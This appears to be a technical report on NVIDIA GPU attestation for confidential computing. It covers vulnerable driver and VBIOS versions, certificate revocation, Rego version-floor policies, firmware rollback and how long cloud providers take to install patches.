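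An old version could still fail attestation if NVIDIA deleted its manifest or withdrew the certificate behind it. Two cases provide evidence on whether NVIDIA does either for drivers with known flaws.

The first case is driver 535.104.05 for Hopper. GCVE lists every R535 data-centre driver for Linux before 535.309.01 as affected by a flaw that NVIDIA has since fixed, so this driver is certainly vulnerable. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, shows the driver's manifest on NVIDIA's server in April 2025, and NVIDIA's guide still uses the manifest as its example of a file to download. But a manifest can be available for download and still fail validation, and neither the wiki nor the guide gives the status of this manifest's certificate.

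The second case is driver 590.48.01 for Blackwell, which appears in Intel's sample token. The token is dated 16 June 2026, three weeks after NVIDIA published the CVE records for its May bulletin. Both GPUs in the token pass every check, and the certificates behind the driver manifest have the status "valid". If Intel copied the sample from a real machine, the driver clearly passed validation, but it is less clear that the driver was vulnerable. The UAE Cyber Security Council includes R590 among the affected branches, but NVIDIA's records omit it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24196* (2026), for instance, lists R580 and R595. A flaw in the branches on either side of R590 was probably in R590 too.

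Neither case is conclusive, but together they make it likely that drivers with published flaws still pass attestation. NVIDIA has a way to block them. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, since December 2024 its attestation service has by default rejected manifests whose certificates are on hold, but NVIDIA uses that status for pre-release drivers, not vulnerable ones.

A customer can settle the question for a particular driver with a simple test:

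1. Choose a driver version that a bulletin lists as vulnerable and that supports the GPU's confidential mode.
2. Ask NVIDIA's manifest service for its list of identifiers and check that the version is there. The identifier for the Hopper driver above is `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05`.
3. Install the driver in a confidential VM that contains no secrets.
4. Run the verifier, and look at the measurement result and the certificate status in the claims.

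A customer can test attestation with a driver known to be vulnerable. If the measurement result is "success" and the certificates are valid, attestation accepts that driver. The result holds only for the day of the test, because NVIDIA could revoke the certificate later. A failure is harder to interpret, because an unsupported combination of driver and VBIOS could also cause it.

Attestation can show directly that fixes are missing. In the same sample token from Intel, the section on the server's processor contains a status of "OutOfDate", a date of 14 May 2025 for the processor's security level, and the numbers of six Intel security advisories. A customer can see that the processor lacks fixes and which advisories to read. The section on the GPUs has only version numbers, which the customer has to look up. Intel's service issued the token even though the processor was out of date, so customers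 have to act on the status themselves.

### Sound GPUs that failed

Attestation can also fail when nothing is wrong with the GPU. The best-documented case involves a repair to HBM3, the memory on some Hopper GPUs. To avoid replacing GPUs unnecessarily, NVIDIA can repair some memory faults by programming fuses on the GPU to permanently switch off the faulty channel. The GPU then continues to work normally.

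The repair changes the GPU's hardware measurements. NVIDIA explains in an advisory that drivers before 550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation fails with a message about mismatched measurements. The advisory lists five affected drivers: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. Its title gives the range only up to 550.90.12, so the list is the better guide for anyone using 550.113. NVIDIA stresses that these failures are not a security vulnerability.

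A manifest can list several allowed hashes for one measurement, so NVIDIA may have solved this for the newer drivers by adding a value for repaired GPUs next to the usual one. The advisory doesn't confirm this.

To the customer, a repaired GPU looks much like one with altered firmware, because both produce a mismatch. NVIDIA suggests that customers show the advisory to their security teams to confirm that the failure has a harmless cause. The advisory alone can't confirm this, because it shows only that a harmless cause exists, and a dishonest operator could cite it to explain away a real problem. A better response is to install driver 550.127.05 or later and repeat the attestation, which the customer can do without the operator's help because it controls the VM image. If the GPU then passes, the memory repair was probably the cause. If it still fails, the repair no longer explains the failure,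 and the customer should keep its data off the machine.

A missing manifest can also make a sound GPU fail attestation. In the forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a prospective H200 buyer pointed to a report that NVIDIA's service had no manifest for VBIOS 96.00.9D.00.02. The service did have one for a newer version, 96.00.BC.00.02. Without the manifest, a verifier has nothing to compare the VBIOS measurements with, even if the firmware is genuine.

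The claims distinguish a missing manifest from a mismatch. If the manifest is missing, `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-fetched` is false. If the verifier found the manifest but the measurements differ, the field is true and `measres` shows a failure. A blocked network connection can also prevent the download, so the customer should first check whether the service lists the VBIOS version. If it doesn't, the operator has to install a VBIOS that NVIDIA has published a manifest for, or NVIDIA has to add the missing manifest.

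## How to refuse machines with vulnerable versions

Three methods can keep secrets off a machine with vulnerable firmware, each under a different party's control. NVIDIA can revoke the certificate behind a reference manifest, so that the version fails attestation for everyone. A customer can set a version floor and release keys or data only to machines that meet it. The hardware can block older firmware from loading, if NVIDIA designed it to and the operator has installed a recent enough release. In practice, customers have to rely mainly on their own version floor.

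### Revocation by NVIDIA

NVIDIA signs each reference manifest and can later change the status of the signing certificate. A verifier checks that status through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), an internet standard for such checks. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the verifier sends the certificate's identifier and, optionally, a nonce. The service returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", along with the period for which the answer is valid. NVIDIA has offered this service for H100 GPUs and their driver and VBIOS manifests since July 2023, and for NVSwitches since August 2024.

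According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a revoked manifest means the driver or VBIOS is "no longer usable" and the user must switch to another version. If the GPU's own certificate is revoked, NVIDIA recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement.

NVIDIA could therefore block a vulnerable driver for every customer within about a day. There appears to be no public record of it doing so. The only attestation advisory it seems to have published is about GPUs with repaired memory, which failed attestation although nothing was wrong with them. NVIDIA may still have revoked a driver without announcing it, and an outsider could check. NVIDIA's manifest service has a public list of identifiers, and the IETF wiki shows how to request it. A script could download each manifest on the list and request the status of its certificate.

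NVIDIA has good reasons to use revocation sparingly. Revoking a vulnerable version would shut out even customers whose configuration the flaw doesn't affect, and customers with a revoked VBIOS could not install the replacement themselves. Revocation makes most sense when a flaw lets the operator read protected data, because running the old version is then worse than an outage.

### What "certificate hold" means

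NVIDIA uses the certificate status "on hold" on a driver manifest to mark pre-release drivers, which it calls "PID drops". A customer who sees this status might conclude that NVIDIA has found a security problem in the driver, because a hold normally means that the issuer has temporarily suspended the certificate.

NVIDIA's attestation service passed these drivers by default until release 3.3, on 5 December 2024. Since then, a customer who wants to use one has had to add the header `X-NVIDIA-OCSP-ALLOW-CERT-HOLD` to the request. A pass from before that date doesn't show that the driver was a finished release.

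Production systems should leave the header out. The NVIDIA claims also include a warning field for certificates on hold. NVIDIA's compatibility matrix lists manifest status, so customers can check a combination before installing it.

### Finding the VBIOS floor for CVE-2024-0141

CVE-2024-0141 is the VBIOS flaw that lets a tenant crash a Hopper GPU. The fix is in HGX firmware 1.6.0, but a policy needs the matching VBIOS version, which NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published. Other releases narrow it down:

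- **The last vulnerable release.** GCVE (2025) matches package 1.5.0 to the build HGX-22.10-1-rc67. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* lists that build with VBIOS 96.00.A5.00.01 for the H100 and 96.00.A5.00.03 for the H200.
- **A later release.** NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 25.06.4* lists build rc80, which is not among the affected builds, with 96.00.D0.00.02 and 96.00.D0.00.03. Lenovo's pairing of HGX firmware 1.7.0 with 96.00.CF.00.02 lowers the upper limit a little further.
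- **The likeliest value.** Gu and colleagues give 96.00.BC.00.01 as the minimum for Protected PCIe. NVIDIA's matrix warns of a fault when that mode runs on firmware 1.6.0, so 1.6.0 evidently supported it. The VBIOS in 1.6.0 is therefore probably 96.00.BC.

For the H100 and H200, 96.00.D9 is a better minimum VBIOS version than 96.00.BC, because choosing 96.00.BC would rely on a guess. NVIDIA identifies 96.00.D9 as the VBIOS in firmware 1.8.0 and requires it for confidential mode with driver 580, so a provider that follows NVIDIA's instructions already has it. This minimum also excludes machines with the debug-level flaw CVE-2025-23301, which affects Hopper firmware up to 1.7.1.

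The same number doesn't work for every Hopper GPU:

| GPU | Last VBIOS known to have CVE-2024-0141 | NVIDIA's minimum for confidential mode with driver 580 | Suggested floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 96.00.A5.00.01 | 96.00.D9.00.xx | 96.00.D9 |
| H200 | 96.00.A5.00.03 | 96.00.D9.00.xx | 96.00.D9 |
| H20 | Unknown | 96.00.D0.00.06 | 96.00.D0.00.06, until NVIDIA confirms the fix |
| H800 | Unknown | 96.00.5E.00.02 | None that the published versions can justify |

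The H800 is harder to judge because its minimum firmware version is lower than the last vulnerable version on the H100. The H800 may have its own line of firmware, in which the fix has a different number, or NVIDIA's minimum may be older than the fix. Customers have to ask NVIDIA which is true. In the meantime, they can reasonably accept 96.00.5E.00.02, since CVE-2024-0141 affects only availability, but they shouldn't record the flaw as fixed.

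The last field of the version causes another problem because it evidently distinguishes boards as well as revisions. In NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2*, one firmware release contains 96.00.DA.00.0C for the H100 and 96.00.DA.00.11 for the H200. A customer that copied the H200 version into its H100 policy would refuse every H100 on that release. Comparing only the first three fields avoids this for both boards.

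Keeping a separate policy for each GPU model is also safer than using one policy that has to identify the model. The claims have a hardware model field, but all four GPUs use the same chip design, GH100, so the field may not distinguish them. A customer should check what the field contains on real machines before relying on it.

### Writing the policy

In NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation*, customers write their policy in Rego, a language for access rules, and the verifier applies it to the list of claims. The central part for an H100 or H200 with driver branch R580 could look like this:

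```rego
gpu_ok(c) if {
    c.measres == "success"
    c.secboot == true
    c.dbgstat == "disabled"
    c["x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-cert-chain"]["x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status"] == "good"
    c["x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-cert-chain"]["x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status"] == "good"

    # VBIOS: fields of equal length, so compare as text
    vbios := upper(c["x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version"])
    startswith(vbios, "96.00.")
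    substring(vbios, 0, 8) >= "96.00.D9"

    # Driver: fields of varying length, so compare as numbers
    [branch, minor, patch] := split(c["x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version"], ".")
    branch == "580"
    [to_number(minor), to_number(patch)] >= [159, 3]
}
```

A complete policy must also require the other checks in the claims, such as the nonce and the signatures, and apply the rule to every GPU. It should reject an empty list of GPUs too, because a rule that must hold for every GPU is automatically true when there are none.

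The policy can compare VBIOS versions as text, but it must compare driver versions field by field as numbers. VBIOS fields are hexadecimal and always two characters long, so alphabetical order is correct as long as all the letters are capitals. Driver fields are decimal and vary in length. A text comparison would rank 580.95.05 as newer than 580.159.03, because 9 comes after 1, and the policy would accept a driver without the May 2026 fixes.

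The policy sets a minimum driver version because the driver package also contains the GSP firmware, which can read protected memory. CVE-2024-0141 alone wouldn't require one. That minimum, 580.159.03, is the fixed version from May 2026. The September bulletin disclosed another 98 driver flaws, so anyone setting a minimum now should use that bulletin's fixed version for their driver branch instead.

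The policy names a branch because a higher version number in another branch does not show that a driver has the fixes. NVIDIA's *Version 570.211.01(Linux)* (2026) describes a driver released on 13 January 2026. That driver would pass a minimum version based on the October 2025 fix for its branch, 570.195.03, but it came out four months before the May bulletin. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists R570 as affected by the vulnerabilities in that bulletin, and the NVIDIA records cited earlier give no fixed R570 version. A policy should therefore leave R570 out, although NVIDIA accepts it for Protected PCIe. NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* lists 595.71.05 as supported for its AI Enterprise software. A customer who prefers R595 can add a second rule with that version after checking that the combination also supports confidential mode.

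Requiring a minimum VBIOS version can't enforce every firmware fix. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists the same VBIOS versions for GPU tray packages 1.8.1 and 1.9.0, but a newer HMC build for 1.9.0 (rc83 instead of rc81). If NVIDIA fixed an HMC flaw only in 1.9.0, the attestation claims from a fixed server and a vulnerable one would look the same.

### Pinning the VM image

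The GPU's claims don't cover the kernel driver, so the customer needs a second condition based on the confidential VM's own measurement. The customer has to list the exact images it accepts rather than set a minimum version, because whether one image is newer than another can't be determined from a hash.

In NVIDIA's template for confidential containers, whoever prepares the deployment must register the VM image's SHA-256 hash with the service that holds the expected values before that service's users release any production keys. If the VM's measurement covers the driver, an accepted image hash also fixes the driver version.

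When a bulletin discloses a driver flaw, the customer has to retire the old image in the right order:

1. Build an image with the fixed driver and add its hash to the list.
2. Move the workloads to the new image.
3. Raise the driver floor in the GPU policy.
4. Remove the old image's hash.

Customers who raise the minimum version first lock out their own machines, and if they forget the last step, the operator can start the old image again and receive the keys.

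The key service is the best place to enforce both conditions, because it can withhold keys from a VM that fails them, leaving no secrets there to steal. The GPU's ready state is a weaker safeguard because, according to NVIDIA, a GPU in the development mode, CC-DevTools, is ready from the start even though attestation fails.

### What stops firmware from going back

An operator who has updated a machine might later reinstall the old firmware, which still has a valid NVIDIA signature. A customer who requires a minimum firmware version would notice at the next attestation. Rollback protection would stop the old firmware from running, so it would also help customers who set no minimum.

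NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading HGX Hopper firmware from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier on machines that use its confidential modes. If the hardware enforces this restriction, the operator can't bring back CVE-2024-0141 or the debug-level flaws. The restriction wouldn't prevent a downgrade from 1.9.0 to 1.8.0.

It is unclear whether the hardware blocks firmware downgrades across the 1.8.0 boundary. Downgrades are possible in general. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a procedure called "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade", and the update tool that NVIDIA (2025) documents has a `force_update` command that an operator can switch on. NVIDIA hasn't said whether forcing a downgrade works across that boundary, but an operator could test this on a spare board. Until someone publishes a result, customers should assume that a determined operator can downgrade, and should keep their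 minimum version requirement.

NVIDIA gives no reason for the restriction. A security reason is plausible because the cut-off is at 1.7.1, the last release with the debug-level flaws. But "not supported" could also mean that the older firmware can't handle some change in the newer one.

An operator who moves to 1.8.0 might be unable to return to 1.7.1, the usual remedy when an update goes wrong. If 1.8.0 had a fault like the one in 1.6.0, which made GPUs disappear from the PCIe bus, the operator might then have to live with it until NVIDIA fixed it. A fault in a later release would be less serious, because the restriction doesn't prevent a return to 1.8.0. Operators should therefore test the first update past 1.7.1 on a few servers before updating the rest.

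The GSP firmware comes with the driver. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how the FSP authenticates the GSP loader before starting it. The steps include a signature check but no check for a minimum version. Nothing there suggests that the GPU would refuse old GSP firmware that is correctly signed, so the minimum driver version and the pinned image have to keep it out.

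Some drivers refuse old VBIOS versions. NVIDIA's *Version 580.126.16(Linux)* warns that the driver won't start on certain Hopper GPUs with a VBIOS older than 96.00.68. NVIDIA lists this as a known issue rather than a security measure, and the minimum version is too low to exclude VBIOS versions vulnerable to CVE-2024-0141.

### How processors make this easier

Intel and AMD give verifiers a security version number, which is a plain counter, so a customer doesn't have to work out which build of which package contains a fix or how version strings sort.

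Intel's policy keyword `sgx_isvsvn_min` sets a program's minimum security version under SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs. The rule passes if the number in the evidence is equal or higher, while `sgx_isvsvn` requires an exact match. The evidence also contains separate security versions for the processor's firmware, and Intel publishes which of those are out of date. TDX works similarly.

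AMD's SEV-SNP reports contain separate security versions for the microcode and several parts of the processor's firmware. AMD also uses these versions to derive the key that signs the reports, so a processor with old firmware can't produce a valid report that lists newer versions.

NVIDIA's GPU claims don't include a security version. If NVIDIA added one, that single number could replace the table of VBIOS versions above, and it would resolve the uncertainty about the H800. NVIDIA already does something similar for the root-of-trust chips in its GB200 switch trays.

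A drawback of security versions is that the vendor decides which flaws justify a higher number. NVIDIA might not raise the security version for a flaw it rated as affecting only availability. A customer who disagreed with that rating would still need the ordinary version numbers to refuse machines with the flaw.

### How strict a floor should be

The best argument for a strict minimum version is that a dishonest operator can choose which machine a customer gets. Even if the provider has patched 99% of its servers, the operator can send the workload to an unpatched one as long as the customer's policy still accepts the old version. Against such an operator, the customer is only as safe as the oldest version its policy accepts.

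A strict floor can also cause an outage. On the day NVIDIA publishes a VBIOS fix, every machine in the fleet may still lack it. A customer who raises the floor that day could then lose all its capacity, with no way to speed up the rollout. The outage may also come later, when a service that has run on patched servers for months can't restart after an incident because the only free servers are unpatched.

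Updating the GPU tray of a DGX H100 that already has the previous release takes about 12 minutes, according to NVIDIA. But the new firmware takes effect only after a cold reset of the whole system, so the operator has to move every customer off all eight GPUs first. Machines that have missed several releases take longer. Supermicro tells owners of H100 boards with firmware older than 1.1.2 to install 1.1.2 and matching firmware for another component before installing anything newer.

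A policy can include a grace period, accepting the old version until a set date and only the new one afterwards. How long the period should be depends on the flaw. For CVE-2024-0141, a month or more is reasonable, because the crash it can cause doesn't expose anything. If a flaw lets the operator read model weights, even a few days may be too long, because a dishonest operator can exploit it throughout the period. Some customers can move their most valuable model to patched machines at once and let less sensitive work continue on unpatched ones until the deadline.

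Before enforcing a new minimum version, the customer should run the policy for a while in logging mode and record which machines would fail. The log shows whether enough capacity would remain and gives the customer a list to send to the provider. It also catches mistakes in the policy, such as an H200 version in the rule for an H100. It also helps if the contract sets a deadline for firmware updates, because the customer can then time the new minimum to that deadline.

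I would not extend a grace period repeatedly.

### Stale answers and machines that are already running

A certificate status can be out of date when the verifier uses it. In NVIDIA's sample, the status response is valid for 24 hours. The operator carries the network traffic between the confidential VM and NVIDIA, so it could record a "good" response and replay it after a revocation until the response expires. A nonce in the request prevents this, and the claims include a field that shows whether the nonce in the response matched. NVIDIA's sample command omits the nonce and skips the signature check, so it is suitable for a demonstration but not for production.

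Caches can also return outdated answers without an attacker's involvement. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a service that customers run on their own premises. The service stores manifests and certificate statuses so that sites without an internet connection can attest their GPUs. A stored answer can't contain a fresh nonce, so these sites should set a maximum age instead and refuse anything older. Release 3.5.1 of NVIDIA's own service, in February 2025, fixed the regular clearing of its cache.

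If no answer arrives, the customer must either refuse the machine or let it through. Letting it through would allow the operator to defeat revocation by blocking the connection, but refusing it means an outage at NVIDIA can stop the customer's service from starting. A local verifier such as Intel's reduces this dependence but does not remove it. A sensible compromise for most customers is to accept a signed answer until it expires and refuse the machine after that.

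A version floor needs no such lookup, because the version is in the signed report. But raising the floor doesn't affect a VM that already has its keys, and that VM can keep running on vulnerable firmware until something makes it attest again. Customers should issue keys that expire after hours or days and require a new attestation for each renewal. A VM that has already decrypted the model still has it in memory after the keys expire, so the customer also has to shut down any VM that fails the new attestation.

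## How long fixes take to reach cloud machines

A customer can raise the minimum version it accepts without an outage only if enough machines already have the fix. That depends on patch lag, the time between a fix becoming available and a given machine running it. NVIDIA's share of the lag is fairly easy to date from its release notes and bulletins, but the cloud provider's share is harder to see because outsiders can't inspect its machines.

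### The stages and who controls them

| Stage | What happens | Who controls the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | NVIDIA learns of a flaw and develops a fix. | NVIDIA, though an outside finder can set a deadline for publishing |
| Fixed release | NVIDIA offers the new driver or firmware for download. | NVIDIA |
| Bulletin | NVIDIA discloses the flaw and names the fixed versions. | NVIDIA |
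| Reference manifest | NVIDIA publishes the expected measurements, without which the new version fails attestation. | NVIDIA |
| Rollout | Someone builds a VM image with the new driver or installs the new firmware on servers. | Provider for firmware and its own images, customer for images it builds |
| Restart | The VM starts with the new driver, or the GPU resets and loads the new VBIOS. | Customer for the VM, provider for the server |

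The order can vary. NVIDIA generates manifests as part of each build, so a manifest may well be available before the bulletin.

Customers usually update the driver in their VMs, and the provider updates the VBIOS, the rest of the HGX firmware and the management controllers. Customers who use the provider's ready-made image must either wait for the provider to update it or install the new driver themselves.

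Cloud providers and customers can delay each other's fixes. NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026) warns that the driver won't start on certain Hopper GPUs with a VBIOS older than 96.00.68. A customer on such a machine can't use this driver, which contains the May 2026 fixes, until the provider updates the VBIOS. A new VBIOS takes effect only after a reset, so a customer who keeps a VM running for three months also keeps the old VBIOS for that time.

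### From private report to fixed driver

The clearest dates for the first stage come from two driver flaws that Quarkslab reported on 18 June 2025. NVIDIA released driver 570.195.03, which heise lists among the fixed versions, on 30 September (NVIDIA, 2025), so the fix for that branch took 104 days.

Most flaws have no public report date, and the date on which NVIDIA reserved the CVE number is a poor substitute. According to MITRE, NVIDIA reserved CVE-2026-24187 on 21 January 2026, 97 days before it released the fixed driver. GCVE (2025) lists CVE-2025-23288 as reserved on 14 January 2025 and published on 2 August, 200 days later.

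These intervals don't show how long NVIDIA knew about the flaws, because vendors reserve CVE numbers in batches. One of the flaws Quarkslab reported is CVE-2025-23280, eight numbers below CVE-2025-23288. If both numbers came from the same batch, NVIDIA reserved CVE-2025-23280 five months before Quarkslab reported the flaw.

### Release and bulletin dates

NVIDIA released driver 595.71.05 on 28 April 2026. NVIDIA (2026) gives the same date for 580.159.03, the fixed version in the R580 branch. The bulletin followed about three weeks later. Vulners dates it to 19 May, but OSG numbered its warning 2026-05-18, so the bulletin may have appeared on the 18th in the United States.

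Sources also give different dates for the January bulletin. BSI's *Nvidia Treiber* (2026), a notice from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, dates it 27 January. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA security bulletin for January 2026 reveals new GPU driver security issues* (2026) reported on 28 January that NVIDIA had published it that day.

| Fixes | Fixed release | Bulletin | Days between them | Dates still missing |
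|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGX firmware 1.6.0 | Missing | 28 February 2025 | Cannot be calculated | Firmware release, VBIOS manifest, rollout at each provider |
| October 2025 drivers | 30 September 2025 (570.195.03) | 8 October 2025 | 8 | Manifest, rollout at each provider |
| January 2026 drivers | 13 January 2026 (535.288.01) | 27 or 28 January 2026 | 14 or 15 | Manifest, rollout at each provider |
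| May 2026 drivers | 28 April 2026 (595.71.05 and 580.159.03) | 18 or 19 May 2026 | 20 or 21 | Manifest, rollout at each provider |
| September 2026 drivers | 9 September 2026 (615.71.09) | 30 September 2026 | 21 | Fixed R580 and R595 releases, manifest, rollout at each provider |

The providers' half of this table is not yet filled in. Azure, Google Cloud, AWS and the specialist GPU clouds may have published the missing dates in image notes, driver tables or security bulletins, so a gap doesn't mean a provider kept the date secret. To complete a row, a reader needs the first date on which a provider offered the fixed version or a later one in the same branch.

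For the January row, the release date of version 535.288.01 comes from NVIDIA (2026). AhnLab's *NVIDIA (GPU Display Driver) Product January 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) connects that version with the bulletin, but its wording leaves it unclear whether the version contains the fixes or needs them. It probably contains them, because heise lists vGPU release 16.12 as the October fix and MITRE's record pairs 535.288.01 with the next release, 16.13.

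In all four driver rows, the fix was available before the bulletin. Customers who install each new driver when it comes out are protected one to three weeks before NVIDIA describes the flaws. But attackers can use that time to look for the flaws by comparing the new open-source kernel modules with the old ones, and then target customers who haven't updated. They may also find hints in the release notes. The notes for 595.71.05 list a new error check in Unified Virtual Memory, the part of the driver where NVIDIA disclosed two flaws three weeks later. The notes don't connect this check to either flaw, and it may have been an ordinary bug fix.

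Patch lag can be counted from the release of the fix or from the security bulletin. If a provider had offered an image with 595.71.05 on 26 May 2026, the lag would have been four weeks from the release but one week from the bulletin. Counting from the release is better for judging how quickly a provider installs updates, while counting from the bulletin is better for estimating how long a known flaw stayed open. A comparison of providers has to use the same starting date for all of them.

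### The September fixes in data-centre branches

The September row is the least useful to a confidential-computing customer. UbuntuHandbook's *NVIDIA 615.71.09 Released with Better Windows Gaming on Linux* (2026) describes 615.71.09 as a new feature branch, and much of what it adds is for games. HardverFokusz.hu gives this version as one example of a fixed Linux driver, so a customer on R580 or R595 has to find the fixed version for that branch in NVIDIA's bulletin.

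The newest R595 driver from before the bulletin, 595.91.07, probably lacks at least some of the September fixes. NVIDIA's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026) dates it to 3 August, 58 days before the bulletin, while the gap in the other rows was never longer than 21 days. The matching Windows version, 596.86, is also not among the fixed Windows versions listed by HardverFokusz.hu (616.56, 610.88 and 582.78).

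The outlook for R580 is better. NVIDIA pairs 580.159.03 with Windows driver 582.53, so 582.78 looks like a later release from the same branch. If NVIDIA fixed R580 for Windows, it probably fixed it for Linux too. None of the listed drivers appears to be from R595, so R595 users should check the bulletin to see whether they need to change branch.

### What slows down a customer's own update

A customer who controls its VM image could install a new driver on the day of its release, but has good reasons to test it first. According to the release notes for 595.71.05, programs on Blackwell GPUs may occasionally fail with illegal memory accesses because the driver sets up some small blocks of data incorrectly. The same warning appears in the August notes for 595.91.07. The driver also needs version 4.3 or later of Data Center GPU Manager, NVIDIA's monitoring software, so some customers have to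 update that as well.

Some problems appear only in confidential mode, so tests on an ordinary GPU won't find them. For example, version 595.91.07 includes a workaround for a fault that made the driver report wrong durations for GPU work when it used the bounce buffer. The fault doesn't expose data, but it could make benchmarks inaccurate or disrupt software that uses these durations to schedule work.

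Cloud hardware can also be incompatible with a new branch. According to the August notes, the 595 driver was incompatible with the EFA network adapter on AWS's P6e-GB200 servers, and NVIDIA added a check to deal with this. That was 97 days after NVIDIA released 595.71.05. Customers on those servers who needed the May fixes could have considered 580.159.03, which came out on the same day as 595.71.05. This is a good reason to look at every fixed branch before blaming a provider for lacking one version.

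Software makers can add another delay if they support only drivers they have tested. The engineering software company Dassault Systèmes responded to NVIDIA's January bulletin with *January 2026* (2026), a notice certifying a workstation driver and vGPU 19.4. The notice is dated 10 February, about two weeks after the bulletin. It covers workstations and virtual desktops, but an AI company whose inference software supports only certain drivers would face the same kind of wait.

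The last step is the restart. OSG warned its sites that some driver updates might require them to restart GPU workloads or reboot. On Linux, installing a package replaces the driver's files on disk, but the kernel keeps using the old version until someone reloads the module. An inventory that reads only the installed package can therefore report a fix that isn't running yet.

### HGX firmware 1.6.0

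HGX firmware 1.6.0 fixed the HMC flaw and the VBIOS flaw that NVIDIA disclosed at the end of February 2025. The UAE Cyber Security Council relayed the warning six days later, on 6 March. These dates don't show when cloud providers installed the firmware.

In August 2025, between five and six months after the bulletin, NVIDIA set a minimum VBIOS for driver 580, which gives a rough deadline. On the H100 and H200, that minimum corresponds to HGX firmware 1.8.0, so a provider that followed NVIDIA's instructions when it adopted driver 580 would have moved past 1.6.0.

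This shows when providers had a strong reason to update, but not when they updated. A careful provider might have installed 1.6.0 within weeks, while one whose customers stayed on driver 570 could have kept older firmware for longer. The power-cycling fault in 1.6.0 also gave providers a good reason to wait for 1.7.0, and a provider that did so would look careless if judged only by the date 1.6.0 appeared.

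### Versions found on real machines

The forum post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)* contains a rare list of the drivers running at one site, the closed network of a financial company. The list covers 11 servers with 55 GPUs:

| Status for CVE-2026-24187 | Driver versions | Servers | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 580.173.02 | 3 | 20 |
| Vulnerable | 535.129.03, 535.261.03, 580.65.06 | 7 | 31 |
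| Unclear | 575.57.08 | 1 | 4 |

The post is undated, but the company probably wrote it after mid-June 2026, judging by the driver versions it mentions. NVIDIA released driver 580.167.08 on 15 June (*Version 580.167.08(Linux)*, 2026), and the post mentions 580.173.02, which has a higher number in the same branch. FreeBSD (2026) added 580.173.02 to its software collection on 2 July.

All seven vulnerable servers also lacked the fixes from October 2025. By mid-June, they were about 250 days behind that bulletin, even though three other servers at the same site had a recent driver. It is unclear whether the server running driver 575.57.08 is vulnerable, because MITRE's record doesn't list the R575 branch. The flaw affects both the older R535 branch and the newer R580 branch, so R575 is probably vulnerable too. The site would have to move that server to another branch to get a fix.

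The list is limited evidence about clouds because it covers one site, where every update needs an offline transfer and formal approval. Most of the GPUs are also A100, L40S and L4 models, which NVIDIA's confidential modes don't cover. But the list shows that servers under one administrator can differ widely in how up to date they are, which a single average for the site would hide.

Intel's sample attestation token describes a machine more like those used for confidential computing. The machine's two Blackwell GPUs were still running driver 590.48.01 seven weeks after the release of 595.71.05, and its processor's security level was 13 months old. Because the token is a published example, the machine may have been a test system that nobody was trying to keep up to date.

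### What to look for in confidential offerings

It is also unclear which driver and VBIOS versions Azure's and Google's confidential GPU machines run. A minimum version in a provider's set-up guide is only the oldest version the provider supports. An onboarding package that installs a particular driver is better evidence, as long as the customer doesn't change the driver. To find the VBIOS version, the customer needs an attestation report from the machine.

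A provider can say it follows NVIDIA's tested configuration without revealing which GPU fixes it has installed. For the first general release of its confidential containers, NVIDIA lists nine software components, down to the version of the virtual firmware, but leaves out the GPU driver and the VBIOS. Two providers could therefore both match the list and have different fixes.

Independent audits and surveys could fill some of these gaps, but we have not yet checked which ones cover GPU firmware. An audit can help estimate patch lag if the auditor chose the servers, read the VBIOS and HMC versions from them, and recorded the dates. An audit that only confirms that the provider has a patching policy doesn't show how quickly the provider installs patches.

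Surveys of vulnerable GPU software need similar care. An internet scan, like the one behind the report that hundreds of GPU servers were exposed to the DCGM Exporter flaw, can find only services reachable from the internet, so it would miss a well-isolated confidential VM and couldn't read its VBIOS version. A security company that surveys its own customers can inspect their machines from the inside, but those customers may be more careful than average, and the scanner usually covers only what runs in the customer's account. A figure for "vulnerable cloud environments" may also count a company with one old test server the same as a company with thousands.

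### Why an available image does not prove a patched fleet

When a provider publishes an image with a fixed driver, customers can use it for new VMs, but existing VMs keep the driver already on their disks. Some customers also pin an image version, so even their new VMs start with the old driver. An image may reach some regions or GPU models later than others, so the first publication date is the earliest that any customer could get the fix from the image.

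The image also contains no VBIOS or HMC firmware, so a provider could publish a new image within a day of a bulletin and leave the firmware on its boards unchanged for a year. Even after the provider starts updating the firmware, updates to servers in constant use may have to wait until their customers leave, and a spare server may return from storage with an old version.

Image dates can also overstate the delay, because a customer who builds its own images may have the fix long before the provider publishes an image that includes it. The date of a provider's image therefore shows how quickly the provider offered the fix, but not what share of machines run it.

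### Measuring lag with attestation reports

An outsider can measure firmware lag more directly by collecting attestation reports over time. The method works for any confidential GPU machine that the public can rent:

1. Before a fix appears, start renting short-lived confidential VMs at regular intervals, in several regions and with each GPU model.
2. In each VM, request a report with a fresh nonce, verify it, and save the original signed evidence with the date.
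3. Record the VBIOS version, and the switch firmware version if the VM includes the switches. Record the driver version only when testing the provider's own images, because otherwise it reflects the tester's choice.
4. Use the certificate for the GPU's permanent identity key to recognise the same GPU when it turns up again.
5. When a fix comes out, work out which VBIOS version contains it, and count how many GPUs have reached that version at each later date.

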